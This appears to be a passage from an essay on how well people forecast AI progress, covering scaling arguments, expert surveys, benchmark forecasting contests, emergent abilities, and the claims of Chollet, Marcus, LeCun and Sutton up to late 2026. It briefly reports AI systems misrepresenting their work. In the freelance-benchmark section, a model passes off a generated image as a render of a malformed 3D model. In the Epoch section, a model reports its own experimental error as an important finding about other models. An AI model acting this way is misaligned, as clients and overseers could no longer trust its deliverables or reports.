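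An explanation for multitask generality came later. In April 2017, Sutskever and two colleagues at OpenAI described a network that had learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. In June 2018, the paper on the first GPT, which Sutskever co-wrote, suggested that a language model learns many tasks because doing them helps it predict text. The paper also reported that the model's performance on several tasks it had not been trained for rose steadily as it learned to predict text. The paper appeared eight months before GPT-2 and nearly two years before GPT-3, but it did not forecast which abilities would appear at what size.

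In May 2018, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They thought this might well continue for a while and that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the time. This was a forecast about compute, an input to AI systems, rather than about multitask generality. Amodei has since described an internal document from 2017 arguing that compute, data and a scalable objective matter more than clever methods. That would be a stronger prediction, but outsiders can't assess it because he kept the document private.

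The idea behind the mechanism predates all of these statements. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who noted that people predict English text better than simple word-counting models do, by about 0.2 bits per character. They asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing that gap. In 2006, Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, offered a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, and Hutter argued that the best compression would require intelligence. The question and the prize show that the idea was known before 2016, though neither was a forecast.

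GPT-3 surprised even Branwen. In the same essay, he writes that he had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion weights, because several large models of 2019 and early 2020 seemed to be gaining less. GPT-3 was well past that size and showed no bend. He asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that the new abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would say which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion weights would have. He also judged GPT-3 unlikely to start an arms race, but most of the largest technology companies were in one within three years.

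| Forecaster | Direction | Many skills from prediction | Particular abilities | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Yes | No | No | Right for hardware |
| Legg, 2009–2011 | Yes | No | In outline | A few years early |
| Sutskever, 2014–2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei, 2018 (published) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sutton, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Branwen, 2020 | Yes | Only after GPT-3 | No | No |

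### Skeptics and surveyed experts

Few skeptics of the 2010s gave dates for particular abilities, and Brooks deserves credit for doing so. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions, many in the form "not earlier than". He expected no conversational program to keep track of a long context and avoid obvious repetition before 2023 in the laboratory or 2025 in public use. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, arguably met that description, so his dates were off by only a few years.

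His predictions about the field were less accurate. He expected the next big thing "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, but the main advance of 2023 was a form of deep learning. He also listed conversation as one achievement among many and did not suggest that the same program would translate, write code and pass exams.

In 2016, Etzioni cited an eighth-grade science test as evidence of how far AI had to go. In September 2019, his own institute announced a program that correctly answered over 90 percent of the test's multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. The program relied heavily on language models that others had trained on general text.

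In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about when 32 AI milestones would become feasible (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander later compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2023 and with a 2022 repeat of the survey.

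| Milestone | 2016, two question types averaged | 2016, direct question | 2022 survey | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
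| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

In November 2025, after Alexander's article was published, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best student had scored 90.

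Alexander found that the 2016 forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". His most striking example is the history essay, which the researchers seem to have dated exactly. But that match depends on how one combines their answers. Alexander used answers to a question that asked directly when the chance would reach 50 percent. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to reach the milestone within a given number of years, which tended to draw more pessimistic answers. Averaging the two sets of answers moves the forecast for the essay to 2026.

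Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts more systematically, checking the same 32 milestones in February 2023. He judged that ten had happened, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, or to come that much sooner.

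The researchers were right about the overall pace but much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28 percent chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22 with ten successes, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore's method rounds many of their probabilities down, which may have worsened their score slightly. He judged that AI had moved faster than they expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

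By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones had happened by the time he wrote, and respondents to the 2022 survey had dated all nine too late. They placed some past events in the future, such as the 2019 poker victory. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year, so they always put a medium-hard problem about six years away. In 2016 that happened to be right. The data partly support him, since the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later in the six years between surveys. The Putnam contest is an exception, because the researchers moved their prediction 24 years earlier and ended up close.

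Neither survey asked directly about multitask generality. The researchers gave separate dates for writing essays, answering factual questions and explaining game moves, and then one program did all three in the same month. Even perfect dates for all 32 milestones would not have shown that a single program would do these tasks together.

### A contest on mathematics and exams

Test scores are a cleaner check than milestones such as a "good" essay, which people can argue about. In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best AI scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. Another, MMLU, is the exam in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla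 later beat Gopher.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to cause errors | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. Steinhardt didn't gloat, because he had thought their predictions too bold and had found it hard to believe their forecast of 52 percent on MATH in 2025.

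"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" predicted even slower progress. It estimated that, if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40 percent, and concluded that scale alone would not be enough. Google's Minerva passed 50 percent the next year with 540 billion weights (5.4 × 10¹¹). The trend in size was a poor guide because Google changed other things too. It trained Minerva further on mathematical web pages and papers, and had it write out its working. Taking the most common answer from many attempts then raised the score from about 34 percent to over 50 percent.

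The verdict on the MATH forecasts depended on a single result. Minerva came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so the forecasters would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Forecasts improved quickly after that shock. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score a year later was 69.6 percent. On MMLU, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent. Both results landed near the middle of the ranges Steinhardt had published in July 2022. He had listed the improvements he thought likely, such as more mathematical training text, and guessed how many points each would add. Most did contribute, though he forgot that new models would also train on more data in general. The Hypermind forecasters were again much too low on MMLU.

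A larger exercise gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on many kinds of questions. The two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which ranged from climate to pandemics. On AI, however, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off despite their general forecasting skill, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

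Extrapolating a trend helps forecasters when the trend measures the right thing. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his AI predictions for 2017 at 0.22, slightly better than chance. He did best where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a subfield was hot.

### Why loss was easier to forecast than abilities

OpenAI predicted GPT-3's loss quite accurately from smaller models, but nobody predicted its arithmetic. One reason is that each ability, like getting Janelle's pronoun right, makes only a tiny difference to the average loss. Abilities also improve at different times, so the average could fall smoothly even if each ability arrived suddenly. Similarly, a national death rate is easier to forecast than the year in which a particular person will die.

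In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, gathered dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to arrive suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 could not judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that its design might be to blame, because it reads only from left to right. But Google's PaLM, which reads in the same direction, did better than chance after training with about eight times as much compute, so GPT-3's failure was apparently due to its scale rather than its design.

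Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
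|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth.

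This explains a good deal, but it doesn't remove the forecasting problem. Someone who wants a sum or a working program needs the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A smooth curve also helps with forecasting only if someone thought to measure it beforehand. There is also evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the sudden gains. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under smoother scoring rules.

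On multiple-choice tests, the probability a model gives the right option rises fairly predictably as the model improves. But the model answers correctly only if that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong option, and those may be rising too. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed in 2024 that this weakens the link between compute and accuracy.

Researchers have since got better at predicting scores on known tests:

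- OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems from models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute.
- Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used small models to predict first the loss on a test's correct answers, and then the accuracy that goes with that loss. In work published in 2025, they predicted the accuracy of two larger models to within two percentage points on four tests, for about 1 percent of the compute.
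- Researchers at Apple reported in December 2025 that a simple formula linking compute directly to accuracy worked better than going through the loss.

Other work is less encouraging. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at New York University re-examined published results in 2025 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39 percent of the tasks. Small changes in the setup, such as which text the researchers used to measure the loss, could change the trend completely. All these methods also require an existing test. OpenAI could have used them to predict how well GPT-3 would add, but only if it had already thought to test addition.

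### What a straight line tells you

In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, publicly debated whether progress toward powerful AI would be gradual. Christiano expected most trends to continue and thought GPT-3 fitted his view well. Another participant plotted language models' scores on a standard text-prediction test and estimated that GPT-3 had arrived only a year or two ahead of the trend.

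Branwen objected that the line predicted the wrong thing. Someone with that chart could say what the loss would be next year, but not at what loss a model would learn from examples, write useful programs or break into other computers. He said that believers in scaling at OpenAI could not have said in 2015 that models would become interesting at about a billion weights and impressive at about 100 billion. Yudkowsky agreed, arguing that if nobody knows how the smooth line relates to the abilities people care about, its smoothness is no reason to expect those abilities to come gradually.

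Christiano answered that researchers do study how loss relates to performance on tasks, and that he was happy to forecast scores, revenue or anything else measurable. He doubted that Yudkowsky could forecast any of it better. Asking for competing forecasts is reasonable, since a theory that predicts only surprises is hard to prove wrong.

They did find one event to disagree about, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky, but only mildly, because he also thought it unlikely. Someone who trusted the two equally before should now trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much as Christiano's.

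Branwen and Yudkowsky had the better argument in 2021 on the narrower question of what you can infer from a trend in loss. The MATH forecasts failed a few months later, although the loss had followed its curve. This is a problem for skeptics too, because if you can't tell from loss when an ability will appear, then a model's failure at some task, even at the largest size yet tried, is weak evidence that the ability is decades away.

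### The believers nobody quotes

Branwen writes that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and that anyone who listened to the right people could have "easily predicted" what followed. But it was hard to know in 2010 who the right people were, because many people with other views were equally confident.

Douglas Lenat, who believed in built-in knowledge, estimated in 1986 that his Cyc project could capture common sense in about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. The project used more than a thousand person-years and many millions of rules without producing general intelligence. Projects that relied on computing power also failed. In the 1990s, Hugo de Garis set out to evolve an artificial brain of a billion neurons in special hardware by 2001, but he did not succeed. In 2009, Henry Markram told an audience that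 scientists could build a working simulation of the human brain within ten years, but he did not succeed either.

If enough people make confident predictions, someone will be right by luck, and that is the prediction people will quote later. If 50 thinkers each back a different approach and each has a 2 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent.

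People can also select among one person's predictions. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) lists his earlier estimates. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could assemble enough computing power for human-level intelligence in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could do it in about 20 years. He didn't arrive at 2020 or 2030 until the mid-1980s. The early estimates depended on spending that never happened, so they weren't simply wrong, but people who praise his foresight tend to quote the later ones.

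OpenAI's record is harder to attribute to luck, because its researchers published the mechanism before spending millions of dollars on a large-scale test that could have failed. By the middle of 2018, a careful reader had a published reason to think that scaling up existing methods might produce general abilities. That reason did not yet justify confidence, and OpenAI's own spending shows how open the question was. Between June 2018 and April 2019, it used about 800 times as much compute to train a system for the video game *Dota 2* as it had used to train the first GPT.

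## What the skeptics said after general-purpose models arrived

Premise 1 of the narrowness argument, that every successful AI system is narrow, became hard to maintain after the release in November 2022 of ChatGPT, which could write essays, translate and produce working code. Many skeptics kept their conclusion and gave new reasons for premise 3, that more data and faster computers will not supply what is missing. They were usually more specific about what was missing than anyone had been in 2016.

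People who replace one argument with another are often accused of moving the goalposts. The accusation is sometimes fair, but anyone who learns from a result also has to change what they say. Skeptics have revised a claim rather than moved the goalposts if they accept the result of the old test, give up whatever it refuted, and say in advance what would count against the new version. They have moved the goalposts if a test they relied on went against them and they still hold the old conclusion as firmly as before.

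### What there was to explain by late 2026

In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method can even slightly beat the standard approximations unless P = NP. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how much computing time certain basic problems need. An internal Anthropic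 model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

Much of this work came from general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had helped solve long-open mathematical problems. Astra also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. According to OpenAI, it also fills in online forms, updates customer records and checks whether website features work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model with different safeguards. In testing, the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices. It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check it.

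An ordinary chatbot user could not necessarily have obtained these proofs, because an internal model may have had extra training in mathematics and the Navier–Stokes solution took thousands of agents. But Astra and Fable are less specialized than AlphaZero, which only played board games, because customers can also use them for other work, such as spreadsheets.

AI also got much better at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11 hours. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put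 the best score at 15.8 percent in July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

Some of the rise up to July came from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Even so, few people who called AI narrow in 2016 would have expected one network to formalize a famous proof and do two fifths of a varied set of freelance jobs to a professional standard.

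### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the most careful of the skeptics' arguments in 2019, before GPT-3. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he wrote that a high score at any task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting factors, each task contributes

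G / (P + E),

where G measures how far the task differs from what the system has met before, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is its experience of the task. If two programs play chess equally well and one needed a thousand practice games while the other needed tens of millions, the first is the more intelligent.

Ordinary tests don't account for prior knowledge (P) and experience (E), so Chollet designed one to limit both. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the official test puzzles are hidden,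 so memorizing answers should not help.

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop later set up the ARC Prize, which runs this test and its successors. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces them with small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is.

| Test | System and date | Score | Cost |
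|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 2020 | 0% | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of o3, December 2024 | 87.5% | About $4,500 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, April 2025 | Under 3% | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 per puzzle |
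| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 0.43% | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, later in 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% | $26,098 or $18,817 for the whole test |

The early results support Chollet. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers increased training compute enormously, but scores rose by only five points. Scores jumped with o3, which reasons at length before it answers, though it was extremely expensive to run at first. A year later, a slightly better score cost nearly 400 times less.

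ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because it measures E directly, as the number of actions a player takes. At launch, the score for a level was the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an agent that solved a level with five times as many actions as a person got 4 percent. This formula partly explains the tiny scores in spring, but the models also misunderstood the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 recorded attempts, describes a common failure in which models correctly worked out what a single action did, then based a false theory of the whole game on it.

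Astra's two scores come from two ways of running the same model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. In that setup, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning effort setting. This seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember their thoughts between moves, although the ARC Prize team believes a truly general system should need only the notes.

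The ARC Prize team had tested about 500 members of the public. On 96 percent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished, and on average it needed about half as many. The team had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games, and reported that it had been wrong.

By the rule above, Chollet's side has revised its claim. The team accepts the result and calls it meaningful progress toward generalization, though it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. In December 2024, Chollet said that general AI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Such tasks seem to be getting harder to make up, since the first test lasted five years, the second about one, and the third around six months.

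Part of Chollet's objection still holds, because the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only experience inside the game. Astra had already trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and perhaps on many practice games. If the denominator of Chollet's formula should include all that training, Astra's intelligence by that formula is still low. This matters less than it seems for predicting what AI will be able to do next year, because a company pays for the training once and can then use the model on any number of new tasks.

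### Marcus: patterns are not enough

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten problems with deep learning. He argued, for example, that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He wanted researchers to combine it with symbol manipulation, not abandon it. In symbol manipulation, a program applies explicit rules to variables, as algebra does. The rule "x + 0 = x", for example, holds for every number, including ones that no training example contained. Marcus made the case again in March 2022 in the magazine Nautilus, in an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

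The title aged badly. But a few months later Marcus did something few skeptics have done and offered a bet with a date. He named five things that he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
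- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

He said that he would lose if AI managed three of the tasks. The last, formalizing proofs, has come closest to a clear result. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to well over a hundred pages and depends on decades of other work, and in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project to formalize a large part of it. Fable's 30 hours do not show that a model can formalize any proof, but few harder examples exist. No model is close to working as a cook. Models can discuss films and novels and write long programs, but people can still disagree about whether they do so "reliably" and whether the code is "bug-free," so the bet could still go either way.

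The successes could support either Marcus or Sutton, because the models that succeeded routinely use symbols. They write and run programs, and submit proofs to Lean. In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that models which call a code interpreter are the hybrids he had been recommending for years.

If Marcus's claim is that reliable reasoning needs explicit rules and variables somewhere, Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for it. Astra described the games in an algebraic shorthand of its own. In one note, it recorded a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". When the ARC Prize team also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code, it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added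 one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

But he also thought people would have to design the combination, and Astra's designers did not build in a maze solver. The model learned to write programs from text and practice, as Sutton would recommend, and it chose when to use one. Designed hybrids have also followed the familiar pattern of leading early. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann and two colleagues, which scored 100 percent on the public games in July 2026 for $2,986. Its designers set up a model to have a runnable simulation of each game built and tested, and to plan with it. Astra then nearly matched that score on hidden games without this setup, though at a higher cost.

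The same thing happened in mathematics. In July 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean, and a second specialized system for geometry. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is dated 18 October 2026, and the Lean version is dated the next day. Lean, the symbolic part, checked that proof but was not needed to find it.

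A proof checker is also weak evidence against Sutton's argument. Its few logical rules apply to all of mathematics and reject only wrong proofs, so this kind of built-in structure does no harm as compute grows.

Marcus's complaint about trust has held up better than his remedy. Models are now extremely good at tasks where a program can check the answer, but much less dependable at tasks without such a check. One freelance project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. According to the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead. The center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which it tuned on older models. The AI judge accepted those models' work about as often as people did, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while the human judges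 passed 6.3 percent. To discover that the bathroom picture was fake, a judge had to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and an AI judge that can't operate the software well won't do that.

### LeCun: language is the wrong foundation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks that AI systems should acquire nearly all their abilities by learning, but that developers train them on the wrong kind of data. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the end of that year ChatGPT could answer such questions, so the strong form of his claim, that text can't teach a model everyday physics, was wrong.

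LeCun had another argument, about errors. A language model produces one token after another, and each has some chance e of taking the answer off course. If no later token can repair the damage, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are never repaired, which is false for models that check their own work. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.001 percent and the longer answer is right 90 percent of the time. LeCun was describing models that couldn't go back and correct errors, but developers have since trained models to do this. The long proofs of 2026 would be impossible if errors simply accumulated.

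His comparison of how much data children and language models take in is harder to dismiss. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, over 50 times less. Much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so the byte count overstates how much a child learns from it. But the comparison still suggests that most of what people know about moving through the world was never written down.

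LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. Predicting video pixel by pixel is wasteful, because nobody can say where each leaf on a tree will be in a second's time. In the joint embedding predictive architecture that he proposed in 2022, an encoder E turns the present scene x and a later scene y into short lists of numbers. A predictor F then tries to get from the first list to the second, which means keeping

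‖F(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

small, where a is the action taken in between. The encoder is free to leave out the leaves. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same list, which would make prediction perfect and useless, so the training has to prevent that. To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in its imagination and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

LeCun's group at Meta tested this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, succeeding 65 to 80 percent of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion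 in March 2026 to build world models.

He had also predicted, in January 2025, that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central part of an AI system. He has until 2030, but so far events have gone against his prediction. The leading systems do take in images as well as text, which is a small move toward his position. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, however, suggest that a language model can build a working model of a strange environment when it needs one.

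However, those environments were simple and fully predictable. LeCun's claim still holds for physical skill. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations with Fable 5.2, but no general model has yet done for physical work what these models have done for mathematics. If LeCun now limits his claim to physical skill, he has revised it, but if he still means that language models can't reason or plan, he has changed the standard for what counts as reasoning or planning.

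### Sutton and Javed: systems that stop learning

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. Nobody has a unit for measuring this, so the fraction can't be tested, but his reason for it can be. He argues that a language model learns only during training, before its developers freeze the weights and sell access to it. He finds it odd that people need the phrase "continual learning", since until recently nobody would have called anything else learning.

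Sutton and Javed base their case on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore an approximation that will become outdated or fail to fit the agent's situation, so the agent has to keep correcting itself. A frozen model can be excellent on average and still be unable to improve at a particular job.

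Patel made the same point in 2025 by comparing the use of a language model at work to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Suppose a student who has never touched a saxophone plays one note badly. The teacher sends him away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the instructions to the next student, who has never played either. No student would learn to play this way, however much the instructions improved.

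Letting the weights keep changing is difficult. New training tends to erase old skills, and ordinary networks also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, as Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and other colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in Nature in 2024. They gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89 percent on early tasks to about 77 percent by the two-thousandth, no better than a single-layer network. The network kept learning when they used continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of the least useful units to random values. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable" too. That claim goes further than the 2024 experiments, which were mainly about keeping the ability to learn. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build a system with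 a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

AI companies have so far relied on having models keep better notes. When a long job outgrows what a model can read at once, the model usually summarizes the work so far, which can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed. OpenAI let Astra keep running notes while programming and search the full record of its work. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning. A model can therefore learn a good deal within a single job even though its weights don't change.

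Tests on real employees' work are closer to what Sutton has in mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at their research group do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but every piece of work they produced would have gone back for revision.

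In some cases, the models failed to learn from the information they had. Fable had many examples of the group's graphic style and still drew a cluttered chart. Astra, running a small experiment on other models, gave them so little room to answer that 22 percent of the attempts produced nothing, then reported this as an important finding about those models. However, Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable usually did it well enough on the first attempt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise the next month with six models, and none met the standard for an employee.

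Much of an employee's value comes from time spent in the same job, which a freelancer starting a new project doesn't have. Fable 5.2 did well at freelance projects but fell short at Epoch, which fits Sutton's argument, although the two tests differ in other ways too. A direct test would keep one system in one job for six months, without retraining by its developers, and measure whether it improves as a new employee would.

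Sutton held this view long before language models existed, so he hasn't changed his standard in response to them. Whether to call a frozen system general is partly a question of definition. It clearly has multitask generality, and a group of such systems could transform or endanger a great deal even if none of them retained anything from the previous month.

### Is scaling running out?

The skeptics of the 2010s doubted that scaling would ever work. Ilya Sutskever had done as much as anyone to prove them wrong, so people noticed when he told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years after that as another age of research, this time with very large computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI could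 do.

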